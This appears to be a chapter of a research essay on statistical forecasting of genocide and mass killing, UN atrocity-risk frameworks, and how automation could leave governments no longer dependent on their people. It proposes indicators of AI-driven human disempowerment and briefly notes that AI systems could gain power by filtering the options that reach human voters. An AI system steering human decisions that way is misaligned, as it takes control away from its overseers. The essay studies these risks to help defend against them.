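If no treaty stops a government from using armed machines against its own people, other countries would want warning. Since the late 1990s, researchers have built statistical models that estimate where mass killing is likely to begin. These models identify countries at risk much better than chance, but most of their warnings are false alarms. They are also based on data from a past in which every ruler depended on human workers and soldiers.

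### Harff's six risk factors

The best-known model is Harff's, which the CIA commissioned in 1998 as part of a Clinton administration effort to improve early warning of genocide. Nearly all genocides happen during or just after internal wars and regime collapses, so Harff asked why some of these crises lead to genocide or politicide and most do not. She compared 35 crises that did with 91 that did not, and found six conditions that helped distinguish the two groups.

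| Condition | Odds ratio | Chance of genocide or politicide if a crisis has only this condition |
|---|---|---|
| Autocratic government | 3.5 | 9% |
| Earlier genocide or politicide since 1955 | 3.4 | 9% |
| Little foreign trade | 2.6 | 7% |
| Ruling elite drawn from an ethnic minority | 2.6 | 7% |
| Exclusionary ideology | 2.6 | 7% |
| Severe upheaval in the previous 15 years | 1.7 | 5% |

An odds ratio shows how much a condition multiplies the odds. In Harff's model, a crisis with none of the six conditions has a 2.8% chance of leading to genocide or politicide, or odds of about 0.029 to 1. Autocracy alone multiplies those odds by 3.5, giving odds of 0.10 to 1, or a chance of about 9%. All six conditions together multiply the odds by about 340, giving odds of nearly 10 to 1, or a 90% chance. When Harff applied the model to countries with armed conflicts in 2001, only Iraq and Taliban-ruled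 Afghanistan had all six.

Neither ethnic diversity by itself nor infant mortality, which Harff used as a measure of poverty, made a difference. Poor countries have more wars and coups, but once a crisis has begun, poverty does not help predict whether it will become genocidal. This finding counts slightly against the formal model by Esteban and colleagues, in which low productivity makes killing more attractive, though infant mortality is a crude measure of what people produce.

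Ideology was the hardest condition to measure. The ideologies Harff counted as exclusionary were strict Marxism-Leninism, government by Islamic law, rigid anticommunism, doctrines of ethnic superiority and strict secular nationalism. None of these categories covers the belief that some people are an economic burden. Someone who knows that a regime committed genocide may be quicker to call its ideology exclusionary. A second team repeated Harff's coding, but presumably also knew which regimes had committed genocide.

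### Why fitting past cases is not forecasting

Harff's model correctly classified 26 of the 35 crises that led to genocide or politicide, and 66 of the 91 that did not. In *Early Warning for the Prevention of Genocide and Mass Atrocities*, Lawrence Woocher (2007) worked out what these results would mean for someone receiving the model's warnings. It would have given 51 warnings, of which 26 were right. This is useful, but less impressive than "74% accuracy" sounds. Of all the crises, 28% led to genocide or politicide. A warning raised that chance to 51%, and the absence of one lowered it to 12%.

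Woocher's more serious objection is that Harff tested the model on the same crises she had used to build it. A model adjusted to fit old cases can fit coincidences in them along with any lasting pattern. The proper test is to build the model on some cases and see how well it predicts others, and Harff had not published such a test.

The forecasts also had practical problems. Harff's February 2005 assessment used trade figures from 2002. Her January 2004 list included Sudan but named southerners and the Nuba as the likely victims, and did not mention the people of Darfur, where fighting had begun the year before. Of 39 genocides and politicides up to 2002, 18 began within a year of the start of the crisis, so a yearly list of countries already in crisis would have missed many of them. Sudden political change also caused errors. The model missed Chile in 1973 and the Philippines in 1972 because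 it used data from the previous year, when both countries were still democracies.

Hazlett argues in *New Lessons Learned* that a flaw in the timing of Harff's data makes it unclear what her model estimates. For crises that led to genocide, Harff used data from the year before the genocide. For the others, she used data from around the start of the crisis. A forecaster can't choose the year this way, because they don't yet know which crises will lead to genocide. For example, Iraq's crisis began in 1980 and Harff dates the killing of the Kurds from 1988, but nobody in 1980 could have known to wait for the data from 1987.

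Hazlett also warns against reading the results as the risk for the coming year. Genocide began in 28% of the crises but in less than 3.5% of the crisis years, so anyone who read them that way would expect about eight times as many genocides as occurred.

When Hazlett used only data from just before each crisis, an earlier genocide and a minority elite no longer helped predict the outcome, but autocracy, exclusionary ideology and low trade still did. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that Harff had found a real pattern but that two of her six warning signs were unreliable.

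Hazlett then built a model based on the idea that threatened regimes use genocide as a strategy. It adds state strength, army size, limits on the ruler's power, and whether the crisis began with a war. He repeatedly fitted it to 124 randomly chosen crises and tested it on the other 18. On average, it identified 76% of the genocides, and 62% of its warnings were correct, compared with 73% and 54% for the corrected version of Harff's model.

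Predicting the year genocide would begin was much harder. Hazlett's model for that task gave 67 warnings, of which 14 were right. But 17 of the 53 false alarms were followed by genocide in later years, so some would still have been worth heeding.

### Testing on later years

Goldsmith, Butcher and colleagues (2013), in *Forecasting the onset of genocide and politicide*, tried to forecast onsets one year ahead for the whole world, including countries not in crisis. Their model has two stages, one for political instability and one for genocide. They fitted it to data from 1974 to 1987 and tested it on 1988 to 2003. The model correctly predicted 90.9% of the onsets and 79.2% of the country-years without one.

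Those percentages hide a very large number of false alarms. AIIA (2016), the Australian Institute of International Affairs, published the counts behind them.

| | Genocide or politicide began | None began |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 10 | 432 |
| No warning | 1 | 1,641 |

The model gave 442 warnings, about 28 a year, and only 2% of them were right because genocide is so rare. There were only 11 onsets to find, while the model wrongly flagged 21% of the 2,073 safe country-years, producing 432 false warnings. Predicting "no genocide" every time would have been right in 99.5% of cases but useless, since it would have missed every onset.

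Genocide or politicide was still much more likely to begin in country-years with a warning (one in 44) than in those without (one in 1,642). The model missed only one onset, Kosovo in 1998.

A shorter list would have had fewer false alarms but missed more onsets. In a separate test that used only earlier years' data for each forecast, the 5% of countries with the highest estimated risk accounted for six of the 11 onsets. Flagging that 5% would have meant warning about six or seven countries a year, or roughly 100 warnings over the whole period, of which about one in 17 would have been right.

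The same team has also forecast events that had not yet happened. Pacific Standard's *Forecasting Future Atrocities* reported that the team's earlier five-year list put the Central African Republic at the top when the country still seemed stable. This was impressive, but one success is little evidence of a method's accuracy when it warns about many countries.

### The Early Warning Project

The Early Warning Project forecasts the broader category of mass killing. *Countries at Risk for Intrastate Mass Killing 2024–25* (2024) describes the project's method as logistic regression, which Harff and Hazlett also used. The regression multiplies each variable for a country by a weight, adds the results, and converts the total into a probability. The weights are the ones that best match the record since 1960.

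The project uses more than 30 variables, but only one or two countries have an onset in a typical year. With so few onsets, the computer can find weights that fit the past by coincidence. If several mass killings happened to follow judicial reforms, for example, the model might treat judicial reform as a strong warning sign even if there were no real connection. Statisticians call this overfitting. To discourage it, the project uses a penalty called the elastic net, so that the computer minimises

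error on past cases + λ × [α × (sum of the absolute weights) + (1 − α)/2 × (sum of the squared weights)]

where λ sets the strength of the penalty and α sets the balance between its two parts. Every weight now has a cost. If a large weight on judicial reform would reduce the error by 2 but add 3 to the penalty, the computer will choose a smaller weight or none. The part with absolute weights pushes weak variables to exactly zero, which removes them from the model. The part with squared weights spreads the weight across variables that measure similar things, such as censorship and freedom of discussion.

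Each Early Warning Project forecast covers two years, but much of the first year has usually passed before the project can publish it, because most of the data for a given year come out several months into the next. The forecast for 2025 and 2026, which used data from 2024, came out on 15 December 2025, according to the project's *Summary Handout* (2025).

In that edition, the ten countries at greatest risk were Myanmar, Chad, Sudan, India, Burkina Faso, Pakistan, Afghanistan, Nigeria, Yemen and Guinea. The ranking covers only new episodes, so for Myanmar and Sudan, where mass killings were already under way, it reflects the risk that another perpetrator would start killing or that killers would target another group. The Wire's *India Among Top Countries at Risk of Mass Atrocities* reported that India had the highest risk among countries without an ongoing mass killing, at 7.5% over the two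 years. China ranked 27th.

As of early December 2026, the 2026–27 edition was not yet out. The last two editions both appeared in the middle of December.

### What a place in the top 30 means

When the project tested its model on later years, about two of every three countries that had a new mass killing were among the 30 it ranked highest. The chance that a top-30 country will have a new mass killing is much lower than two in three.

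The project covers 168 countries, and on average a mass killing begins in 1.4% of them each year, or about 2.4 countries. About 1.6 of those should be among the 30 countries it ranks as highest risk.

| | Countries | Expected onsets in a year | Chance for each country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 30 | 30 | 1.6 | 5.2% |
| All others | 138 | 0.8 | 0.6% |
| Total | 168 | 2.4 | 1.4% |

In any one year, about 95% of the countries on the list will have no new mass killing. Listed countries are still about nine times as likely to have one as the countries ranked below them, and a list of 30 countries chosen at random would include only 18% of onsets. If a country's risk stayed at 5.2% a year for a decade, its chance of at least one onset would be about 41%.

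Even 5% a year for the top 30 may be slightly too high. The model's average estimate for the two years 2024–25 was 1.6%, but a rate of 1.4% a year would imply about 2.8%. Reducing the 5% by the same proportion gives a yearly figure nearer 3%.

A 5% chance easily justifies sending analysts to study a country, which is mainly what the project recommends, but hardly justifies sending troops. Some apparent false alarms may also have been correct warnings of killing that somebody then prevented. Harff's model predicted a genocide in Indonesia after President Suharto's regime began to collapse in 1997. None occurred, but Harff thinks one would have without the international intervention in East Timor in 1999.

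Forecasts of war deaths look more accurate. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO 2025) reports that its VIEWS model correctly predicted seven of the ten deadliest countries of 2024. But countries with a very deadly war one year often have one the next, which makes war deaths easier to predict than the onset of mass killing.

### Why the predictors are not causes

A variable can help to predict mass killing without causing it. The Early Warning Project gives the example of population, which improves the forecast because large countries have had more mass killings, even though a large population does not cause killing. Countries are also at greater risk if they have stayed out of a UN agreement that lets individuals complain to a committee about violations of their civil and political rights. Persuading a dictator to sign it would not necessarily make the country safer, because governments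 that sign probably already differed from the others before signing.

Harff is more willing to call her risk factors causes. She suggests that foreign trade makes leaders less likely to target minorities, since they have more to lose. That is plausible, but she also describes openness to trade as a sign that a government respects the law. Woocher points out that if openness is mainly a sign, outsiders could open their markets to a repressive regime without reducing the danger.

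One of Hazlett's results shows how misleading it can be to read a model's weights as causes. Crises that began with a war were more likely to lead to genocide at some point. Yet in the model for the coming year, an ongoing war lowered the predicted risk of genocide, which could be misread as evidence that war protects civilians. The risk is probably lower because wars go on for years while most coups end quickly, so a war's higher total risk is spread over many more years.

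Researchers therefore need more than a good forecasting model to find out whether dependence on labour protects people. Even if oil income improved the forecasts, some other feature of oil states could be the reason. The same problem weakens the resource-rent regressions.

### Forecasting something that has never happened

The Early Warning Project's *Countries at Risk for a New Intrastate Mass Killing* uses 30 variables, including coups, battle deaths, censorship, discrimination and the distribution of power between rich and poor. None measures how much a government needs its people's labour, and the list omits employment, the share of revenue that comes from taxes, and income from oil and minerals. The project has therefore not tested whether a government's dependence on its people protects them, so the accuracy of its forecasts is not evidence for or against that idea.

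Dangerous speech is missing for a different reason, which is a lack of suitable data. According to the project, it might be a useful predictor, but every variable must cover nearly all countries, go back at least to 1960 and be regularly updated, and no data on dangerous speech meet those conditions. A measure of automated policing would not meet them either. Even if someone compiled one, it would be close to zero for every country in almost every year since 1960, and a regression cannot estimate the effect of something that has hardly varied.

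The Early Warning Project does not forecast mass killings that armies commit in other countries, partly because invasions and wars between states have been so rare since 1945 that there are too few examples. A forecast of how a government would act if it could do without its people would have no examples at all to draw on.

Coups, civil wars and harsher repression are some of the more likely routes to mass killing. If an AI transition led to any of them, existing models would probably detect the danger, though a year or more late. A quick seizure of power in a democracy would be harder to detect, for the same reason that Harff's model missed Chile.

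The models would forecast less accurately if AI changed what their variables mean. In Hazlett's model of whole crises, a larger army is associated with a higher risk of genocide when little limits the ruler's power. The model measures army size by counting military personnel, so if a dictator replaced most soldiers with machines, the estimated risk would fall, even though fewer people could refuse an order.

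Low risk scores for rich democracies have a similar weakness. Harff considered the risk in countries like France negligible. That is sound while the French state needs its taxpayers, officials and soldiers, but it is no basis for assuming the risk would stay negligible if the state needed none of them.

Relationships in these data can also shift without new technology. Hazlett found that, with other conditions held at their average, the yearly risk of genocide during a crisis fell from about 3% in the mid-1970s to less than 0.5% in the 2000s. No measured condition changed the risk as much, and the model does not explain the drop.

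Waiting for evidence would be slow as well as dangerous. If one highly automated state went ten years without a mass killing, researchers could rule out only a risk above about 26% a year, because a state with that risk would have a 5% chance of getting through the decade without one. To rule out a risk above about 3% a year, which is twice today's average for all countries, they would need ten such states to go ten years each without a mass killing.

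Forecasters could learn something sooner from states that already depend on their people to different degrees. They could add a variable to their models, such as the share of revenue that comes from taxes or the share of soldiers who are foreign, and check whether it improved forecasts for years not used to fit the model. A clear improvement would give some support to the idea that being needed protects people. A failure would be harder to interpret, because even the least dependent states today still need people to guard the oil fields and staff the police.

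## Warning indicators for an AI transition

Analysts who watch a single country can use anything observable, unlike a forecasting model, so they could start looking for the effects of AI now. UN agencies and researchers regularly use the Framework of Analysis for Atrocity Crimes, a checklist that the UN's genocide prevention office published in 2014. The United Nations' *Letter dated 22 January 2016 from the Secretary-General* (2016) contains the full text and recommends it to every member state.

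### What the UN framework would catch

The framework has 14 risk factors, each with a list of signs to look for. Eight apply to all atrocity crimes, and there are two more each for genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes. The UN office does not rank them, because their importance varies from country to country. It says that many societies have some of the risk factors without suffering atrocities, but that atrocities rarely happen where most are absent.

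| Risk factors | Use in an AI transition | What they cover of economic redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| Past abuses; weak state institutions; missing protections, such as a free press; threats to people whom the laws of war protect; threats to aid workers and peacekeepers | Unchanged | Little or nothing |
| Motives | Unchanged | The economic interests of elites, but not the cost of supporting people |
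| Discrimination; signs of intent to destroy a group | Unchanged | Nothing, since they concern national, ethnic, racial and religious groups |
| Armed conflict and instability; triggers | Mostly unchanged | Mass unemployment and sudden changes in the workforce, as causes of unrest |
| Capacity to commit atrocities; preparation; signs of a systematic attack; signs of a plan to attack civilians | Could mislead | Nothing |

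AI would distort the capacity factor most. Signs of capacity include available personnel, the ability to recruit large numbers of supporters, and a strong culture of obedience. According to the United Nations, anyone who lacks one or more of the listed capacities will probably fail to carry out an atrocity or find it very difficult. With automation, a government with few soldiers and no militia would wrongly look harmless to an analyst, and Hazlett's model would make a similar error.

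Analysts look for signs that a government is preparing for mass killing, such as new militias, large arms purchases and the mobilisation of troops against civilians. A government that already owned thousands of drones for border patrol could attack a city without any of these steps by changing the drones' instructions, which satellites would not detect. Emergency laws, communication blackouts, the expulsion of aid groups and the transfer of people to camps would still be useful warning signs.

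The framework covers unemployment only as a possible cause of instability. If a government paid everyone an allowance and there was no unrest, an analyst would find no economic instability to report, even if the government no longer needed anyone's work. The closest it comes to covering bargaining power is a question about whether threatened groups have the resources and allies to protect themselves.

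In April 2026 the UN Secretary-General called for specific risk indicators to be in use well before a crisis. The United Nations' *Sustained implementation of the responsibility to protect* (2026) adds that the processes leading to atrocities can occur anywhere, in peace as well as war. This would justify monitoring rich, peaceful countries. But the report describes these processes as the exclusion of "identity-based groups", a phrase that fits an ethnic minority much better than people replaced by machines.

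### Proposed revisions

D'Alessandra and Gildea (2024), in *Technology, R2P, and the UN framework of analysis for atrocity crimes*, asked how the UN should take account of digital technology. In their 2022 paper for the Stimson Center, they had already reviewed six of the framework's 14 risk factors and proposed specific changes. They thought the basic motives for atrocities would stay the same, although unequal access to technology could create new grievances.

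Their clearest finding is that the framework does not mention a government's ability to track and find its victims, which surveillance technology has greatly increased. They also point out that the framework directs analysts to official documents and media records, but officials may reveal their intentions through unofficial social media accounts, as in Myanmar. Fake videos could be used to prepare for violence, for instance by showing a massacre that never happened.

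Many governments now buy AI surveillance lawfully, so a purchase by itself is weak evidence of atrocity risk. D'Alessandra and Gildea therefore suggest looking at the safeguards in place before and after a system goes into use. They recommend revising all six factors, reviewing the other eight, and adding instructions for measuring each sign, because the framework has none. They also want international norms on the sale of surveillance systems and autonomous weapons.

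These changes would help, but D'Alessandra and Gildea's Stimson Center paper discusses autonomous weapons only under war crimes, where the problem is whom to hold responsible. When it discusses perpetrators' capacity, it considers how technology could help them recruit more supporters. The AI argument is instead that they will need fewer.

The Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect, a research and advocacy group in New York, said in June 2026 that it includes technology in its monitoring of individual countries and urges governments to consider atrocities when they write rules for technology. In September it joined five governments and a UN human rights unit for a discussion of AI. Its 2024 brief covers tools from satellite imagery to internet shutdowns. None of this work deals with economic redundancy.

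### Measuring disempowerment

AI researchers have started to propose warning indicators. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al.) proposes tracking AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, along with the fraction of major company decisions that AI systems make and how much AI systems spend without supervision. For governments, it suggests measuring how complex laws have become and how large a part AI plays in courts, policymaking and security. The paper gives no current values for any of these measures and leaves open the level at which a loss of influence becomes critical.

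Moon and Boudreaux (2026) make the most precise proposal in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, published by the research organisation RAND. They measure power by counting coalitions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a question when they agree, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it being decisive. On a committee of five that decides by majority, any three members are a minimal decisive coalition. If AI systems held two of the seats, they would still need a human vote to win, but with three they could decide everything by themselves.

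Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions (groups able to determine an outcome) are distributed, how small the smallest ones are, and how many of their members are human. When power is fully concentrated, a single minimal coalition decides everything. They also warn that AI systems could gain power by choosing which options reach the people who vote. A five-member committee could then be entirely human, and counting the seats humans hold would not reveal the problem.

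A government's headcount is also a poor measure of how much it depends on people. Suppose a commander has 500 men and a massacre takes 100. At least 401 would have to refuse to prevent it. If machines cut the number needed to ten, 491 would have to refuse. But if the commander then dismissed everyone except those ten, one refusal would be enough, at least until a replacement arrived. Analysts would need to estimate how many refusals it takes to stop an order, which depends on spare personnel as well as the size of the job.

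Other proposals are less developed. *The AI Power Disparity Index* outlines a combined measure of the power that companies, governments and other groups have over one another through AI. It completes the first of ten recommended steps for building an index and leaves the choice of data to a panel of experts. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) defines a person's power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals, then combines individual scores into a total that an AI system could try to raise. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for signs of disempowerment in real conversations with AI, but distinguishes this kind of disempowerment from the more permanent, structural loss of power that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

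Simpler measures of AI use are easy to collect but hard to interpret. The website *Tracking AI Influence* gathers figures on AI's role in the economy, culture and government. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* argues that such figures do not separate uses that give people power from uses that take it away. For example, a programmer who gets AI to write all the code may have more control over the result than before.

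Individual events have the same problem. Albania appointed an AI system called Diella as a government minister, and the *Gradual Disempowerment Monthly Roundup* lists the appointment among its warning signs. Diella began as a chatbot for online public services, and its new title does not show whether Albanian officials have handed any real decisions to it.

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* proposes sending human supervisors some decisions they ought to reject and seeing whether they notice. An army could run this test on officers who approve targets. If they approved 95 of 100 planted errors, their review would offer almost no protection, however many officers there were. A commenter adds that supervisors may also notice a mistake but keep quiet, for example because they fear being held liable, and the test could miss that.

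### Eight indicators and their current values

Taxes are the easiest indicator to measure. The OECD's *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025) reports that in 2023 the average member country got 23.7% of its tax revenue from personal income tax and 25.5% from social security contributions. Together these made up about 49%, compared with 11.9% from corporate income tax. Another 31% came from taxes on consumption, and most people pay for what they consume out of wages. So as much as four-fifths of tax revenue may depend on ordinary people having an income.

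Some personal income tax falls on capital and pensions, and the OECD (2025) has begun to separate this from tax on wages, using data from 29 countries. Governments are also taxing wages slightly more heavily. The Irish Times' *Taxes on wages hit 10-year high across OECD countries* (2026) reported that taxes took 35.1% of the cost of employing an average single worker in 2025, the highest share since 2016.

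Comparisons between countries can be misleading, however. Income tax and social contributions provide 45% of tax revenue in Norway, an oil state, and only 15% in Chile. Chile relies on value added tax instead, so its lower share does not mean that the state is three times less dependent on its people.

Control of AI is harder to measure. Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of each company's market share. Dividing one by the index gives the equivalent number of equal-sized companies, so an index of 0.25 is equivalent to four. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) applies the index to business ties between companies. It finds an index of 0.054 for computing and hardware, equivalent to about 18 equal-sized companies, and 0.036 for AI models, equivalent to about 28. Concentration increased between December 2022 and June 2026.

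Power can be concentrated even when business ties are widely dispersed, because the number of ties a company has does not measure its power. A company with the world's most capable model could have fewer business partners than a firm that resells cheap chips. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of bottlenecks in the AI supply chain, also cites the economist Carl Shapiro's argument that concentration alone is not a reliable measure of market power. Concentration is an even less direct measure of political power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that anyone who predicts disaster from concentration has to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why nobody can correct it. Owning an AI system may not even mean controlling it. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that a cyber-attack on an automated army could give the attacker control of that army.

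The best sources for the other indicators are the International Labour Organization's data on labour's share of income, the V-Dem project's yearly ratings of democratic institutions, and the UN refugee agency's count of stateless people. Nobody has good international data on how politicians talk about people who do not work.

| Indicator | Historical reason | Data source | Latest value | How it could mislead |
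|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tax revenue from labour | States that relied on oil abused their citizens more | OECD | About 49% on average (2023) | Varies with the design of the tax system |
| Labour's share of income | Bengal's labourers starved when their pay bought less food | ILO | About 52% worldwide (2024) | Includes executives' pay, and can fall when a few very profitable companies grow |
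| People whose cooperation policing, war and administration require | Disobedience by whole armies has protected crowds | Staffing and procurement records | No accepted measure | Headcount ignores how easily a government can replace those who refuse |
| Control of the largest AI systems | Small groups of leaders usually decide on mass killing | *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* | Equivalent to 18 equal companies in hardware and 28 in models (June 2026) | Counts business ties, not computing power or political control |
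| Emergency powers and weakened courts | Autocracies were more likely to commit genocide in a crisis | V-Dem | 45 countries becoming more autocratic (2024) | A coup can happen between two yearly ratings |
| Legal exclusion from benefits or identity papers | Germany took citizenship from Jews, and Myanmar denied it to most Rohingya | UN refugee agency; benefit laws | 4.4 million known stateless people (2024) | Many governments do not count stateless people |
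| Talk of non-workers as a burden | German officials called patients and prisoners "useless eaters" | Speeches, newspapers, social media | No comparable data | Common in welfare debates, and talk of a threat is a stronger sign of killing |
| Dependence on revocable transfers | Britain closed Ireland's soup kitchens months after they had fed three million people a day | United Nations; household surveys | 239 million people in urgent need of aid (start of 2026) | A legal right to a pension is much harder to revoke than aid |

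The 239 million are people in wars and disasters, not people replaced by machines, but their situation shows what depending on transfers that can be withdrawn can mean. Some refugee camps have existed for decades, and their residents survive mainly on aid. According to the United Nations, aid money is falling, which forces agencies to choose which extremely vulnerable people to help.

Adding up the eight indicators would be a mistake, because one policy can move several of them. Suppose a government taxed AI companies and gave everyone a generous basic income. The share of revenue from labour would fall and dependence on transfers would rise, so the country would look more dangerous than one that let its unemployed go hungry. The warning would be partly right, because such payments give the state leverage. But without the basic income, people would be in danger much sooner.

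### Would the list have worked on oil states?

States that rely on resource income offer a rough test of these indicators, since their governments already depend less on taxing workers. Four cases suggest how the list would have performed.

| Country and date | Income mainly from oil | Weak courts or emergency rule | Group without citizenship | Armed rebellion | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
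| Norway, today | No, about 30% | No | No | No | Peace |
| Kuwait, early 1991 | Yes, in normal years | Yes | Yes | No | Mass expulsion and some killings |
| Iraq, 1987 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mass killing of Kurds in 1988 |
| Sudan, 2002 | Increasingly | Yes | No | Yes | Mass killing in Darfur from 2003 |

The list easily separates Norway from the others, though fewer than eight indicators would do that too. It fails to separate Kuwait from Iraq. Kuwait's ruler suspended parliament in 1986 and imposed martial law after the Iraqi occupation ended in February 1991. At least about 100,000 long-term residents, known as Bidoon, had no nationality. Many Kuwaitis also saw the country's Palestinians as traitors because the Palestinian leadership had sided with Iraq.

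About 400,000 Palestinians lived in Kuwait before the Iraqi invasion, many of them teachers, engineers and officials. Roughly half left during the occupation, and Kuwait drove out most of the rest afterwards despite their skills. Its oil wealth made them easier to do without. Kuwaiti soldiers and vigilantes killed some Palestinians, but there was no mass killing.

Sudan would have looked safer than Kuwait on the eight indicators, because Darfuris were citizens, few of them lived on state payments, and oil was only beginning to replace other revenue. Of the factors compared, armed rebellion best separates the two mass killings from the other cases. It is on the UN's list but is not one of the eight indicators.

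Four cases chosen with the outcomes already known prove little. In a proper test, researchers would score every resource state on the indicators for every year without knowing what happened next, which is difficult because most researchers know the history. Even this test could not assess the two indicators most specific to AI, because all four governments needed soldiers and officials and none had advanced AI.

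Still, the result fits the wider evidence that oil income raises the risk of mass killing modestly at most. The economic indicators are better at showing how little people could do if a government turned against them than at predicting whether it will. To forecast killing, an analyst would also have to look for signs of rebellion and for leaders describing a group as a threat.

The economic indicators should be more useful for predicting neglect and loss of power, because neither outcome requires a rebellion or a decision to kill. Kuwait's Bidoon survived, so their case would count as a success on an index of mass killing, but many struggled to get legal jobs, schooling and healthcare because they lacked papers.

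### Slow indicators and fast triggers

The United Nations distinguishes structural conditions, such as weak institutions, from triggers that turn a general risk into a likely atrocity. Its triggers include elections, irregular changes of power, attacks on leaders and sudden shocks to the workforce. An AI transition would have both structural conditions and triggers. Labour's share of income might fall over ten years, and a leader who controlled an automated army could declare an emergency overnight.

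Slow indicators can identify countries that need closer monitoring, but they are out of date by the time they are published. OECD countries take about a year and a half to produce final tax figures. Suppose the share of tax revenue from labour fell from 50% to 20% over five years, at a steady six points a year. When the true share had reached 32%, the latest final figure would still be 41%. This delay matters little while tax systems change slowly, as they have for decades, but AI could change them faster.

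A useful warning indicator has to change before people lose their bargaining power, while somebody can still act on it. A rise in deaths among people without work would be strong evidence of neglect, but those people could do nothing about it if they could no longer vote, strike or find soldiers willing to side with them.

A sharp fall in labour's share of income may come too late to warn workers, because strikes would already have lost most of their force, but voters could still change the government in a fair election. Labour's share could also be falsely reassuring early on, if wages rose before they collapsed.

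Contracts and laws usually change before the distribution of power does. A government has to order autonomous weapons, decide who may command them and train operators before it can dismiss the soldiers they replace. Analysts could watch for a law that lets one office control all of these weapons, or for an army that stops recruiting while its drone budget grows. They would miss secret programmes, and governments would make many such purchases for ordinary military reasons.

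Another early measure that Moon and Boudreaux suggest is whether an organisation could restore human decision-making if it had to. That takes people who still know how to do the work. A police force could test this by switching off its AI systems for a week each year. If it could no longer police a city without them, the government would have lost an option it might later need, even if every officer still had a job.

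## Intervention from outside: diplomacy, sanctions, peacekeeping and prosecution

A warning helps only if somebody acts on it, and when the likely killer is a government, other states may have to be the ones to act. They can condemn the government, impose sanctions, send peacekeepers, prosecute its leaders or invade. Researchers have studied the effects of most of these tools in past mass killings, and some seem to save lives. But in most of those cases the outsiders were stronger than the killers, which may not be true in an AI transition.

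### What states have promised

Article I of the Genocide Convention obliges states to prevent genocide as well as punish it. Serbia was the first state the International Court of Justice found to have breached that duty, in *Bosnia and Herzegovina v. Serbia and Montenegro* (2007). Bosnian Serb forces murdered about 8,000 Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica in July 1995. Serbia had armed and paid those forces but did nothing to restrain them.

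The court held that a state must use all means reasonably available to prevent genocide from the moment it learns, or should have learned, of a serious risk, but it does not have to succeed. How much it must do depends on its influence over the likely killers, wherever they are, so a country that supplies their weapons must do more than one with no ties to them. A state cannot excuse itself by proving that its own efforts would have failed, because several states together might have succeeded. Law Times' *Responsibility of states for genocide crimes* explains that Serbia still paid no compensation, because nobody had shown that the genocide resulted from its inaction.

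In 2007 the court also held that a state breaches the duty only if genocide follows, so the duty is hard to enforce in time to save anyone. Pavlopoulos (2026), in *The Obligation to Prevent Genocide*, reads the court as recognising that a serious risk may be enough for a breach. If later judgments confirm this, one state could in principle win a case against another before the killing starts.

Courts are slow, however. The Gambia sued Myanmar at the International Court of Justice in 2019, and in January 2020 the court ordered Myanmar to protect the Rohingya and preserve evidence. Myanmar broke the order on evidence, according to IIMM's *ICJ*, a summary by UN investigators. The final judgment came more than nine years after the massacres and gave Myanmar two years to report on how it will make amends. Myanmar called the ruling unfair, according to AFP's *Myanmar says international court's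 genocide ruling unfair* (2026). The UN Security Council can enforce the ruling, but the former US war crimes ambassador David Scheffer considers that unlikely in the Council on Foreign Relations' *With Genocide Ruling, Justice Finally Descends Upon Myanmar and the Rohingya* (2026). The United States, China and Russia, he notes, can each veto enforcement.

The responsibility to protect is broader than the duty to prevent genocide but has less legal force. At a UN summit in 2005, every member state accepted that it must protect its own population from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. States also agreed to help each other do this, and said they were prepared to act together through the Security Council, by force if necessary, when a government "manifestly" fails to protect its people. Forlati notes that it is not always clear how far commitments of this kind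 are legally binding. The duty to prevent genocide is binding because it is in the Convention.

The duty to prevent genocide would probably not cover people killed for being an economic burden. The responsibility to protect would cover them, because it includes crimes against humanity, which can be attacks on any civilian population. Letting the same people die to save money is harder to describe as an attack, and taking away their political influence without violence would violate neither commitment.

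### Soldiers and peacekeepers

The political scientist Matthew Krain studied every genocide and politicide under way between 1955 and 1997. In *International Intervention and the Severity of Genocides and Politicides* (2005), he found that foreign military intervention made the killing less severe if the intervening army opposed the perpetrators or helped their victims. Impartial interventions made no clear difference. Krain studied only killings that had already begun, so his results do not show whether a threat to intervene would prevent them from starting.

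Governments that intervene against the killers usually have reasons of their own. In 1979 Vietnam overthrew the Khmer Rouge and Tanzania overthrew Idi Amin in Uganda, but each of the fallen regimes had first attacked the country that overthrew it.

The evidence on peacekeepers is better. In *United Nations Peacekeeping and Civilian Protection in Civil War* (2013), Lisa Hultman, Jacob Kathman and Megan Shannon compared the number of UN personnel with the number of civilians killed each month in African civil wars from 1991 to 2008. Their model predicts about 106 civilian deaths a month in an otherwise average conflict with no UN troops, and fewer than two with 8,000 troops. Police also helped, but unarmed observers did not.

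A fall from 106 to two is suspiciously large. If the UN tends to send large missions once the fighting is dying down, some of the decline would have happened anyway. There is also evidence that the UN often goes to the hardest cases, which would make peacekeeping look less effective than it is. Barbara Walter, Lise Howard and Virginia Page Fortna reviewed the statistical research in 2021 and concluded that peacekeeping substantially reduces violence and makes peace last longer, despite well-known failures such as Srebrenica.

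But the AI argument is about governments, and peacekeepers are much less effective against them. In a 2019 study of individual districts, Hultman and two colleagues found that peacekeepers reduced killing by rebels but struggled to protect people from government forces. UN missions generally need the host government's consent, and a government can obstruct them or tell them to leave.

### Condemnation, sanctions and trials

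Condemnation requires almost no resources. In *J'accuse!* (2012), Krain studied genocides and politicides from 1976 to 2008 and found that the killing tended to become less severe after criticism from Amnesty International, the Western press or the UN's human rights commission. He suggests that perpetrators respond because they want to protect their reputation and avoid stronger measures. But critics tend to speak up when a massacre is at its worst, and many massacres would have slowed after that point anyway. Emilie Hafner-Burton's earlier study of 145 countries found that governments often responded to criticism by reducing some abuses while continuing or increasing others.

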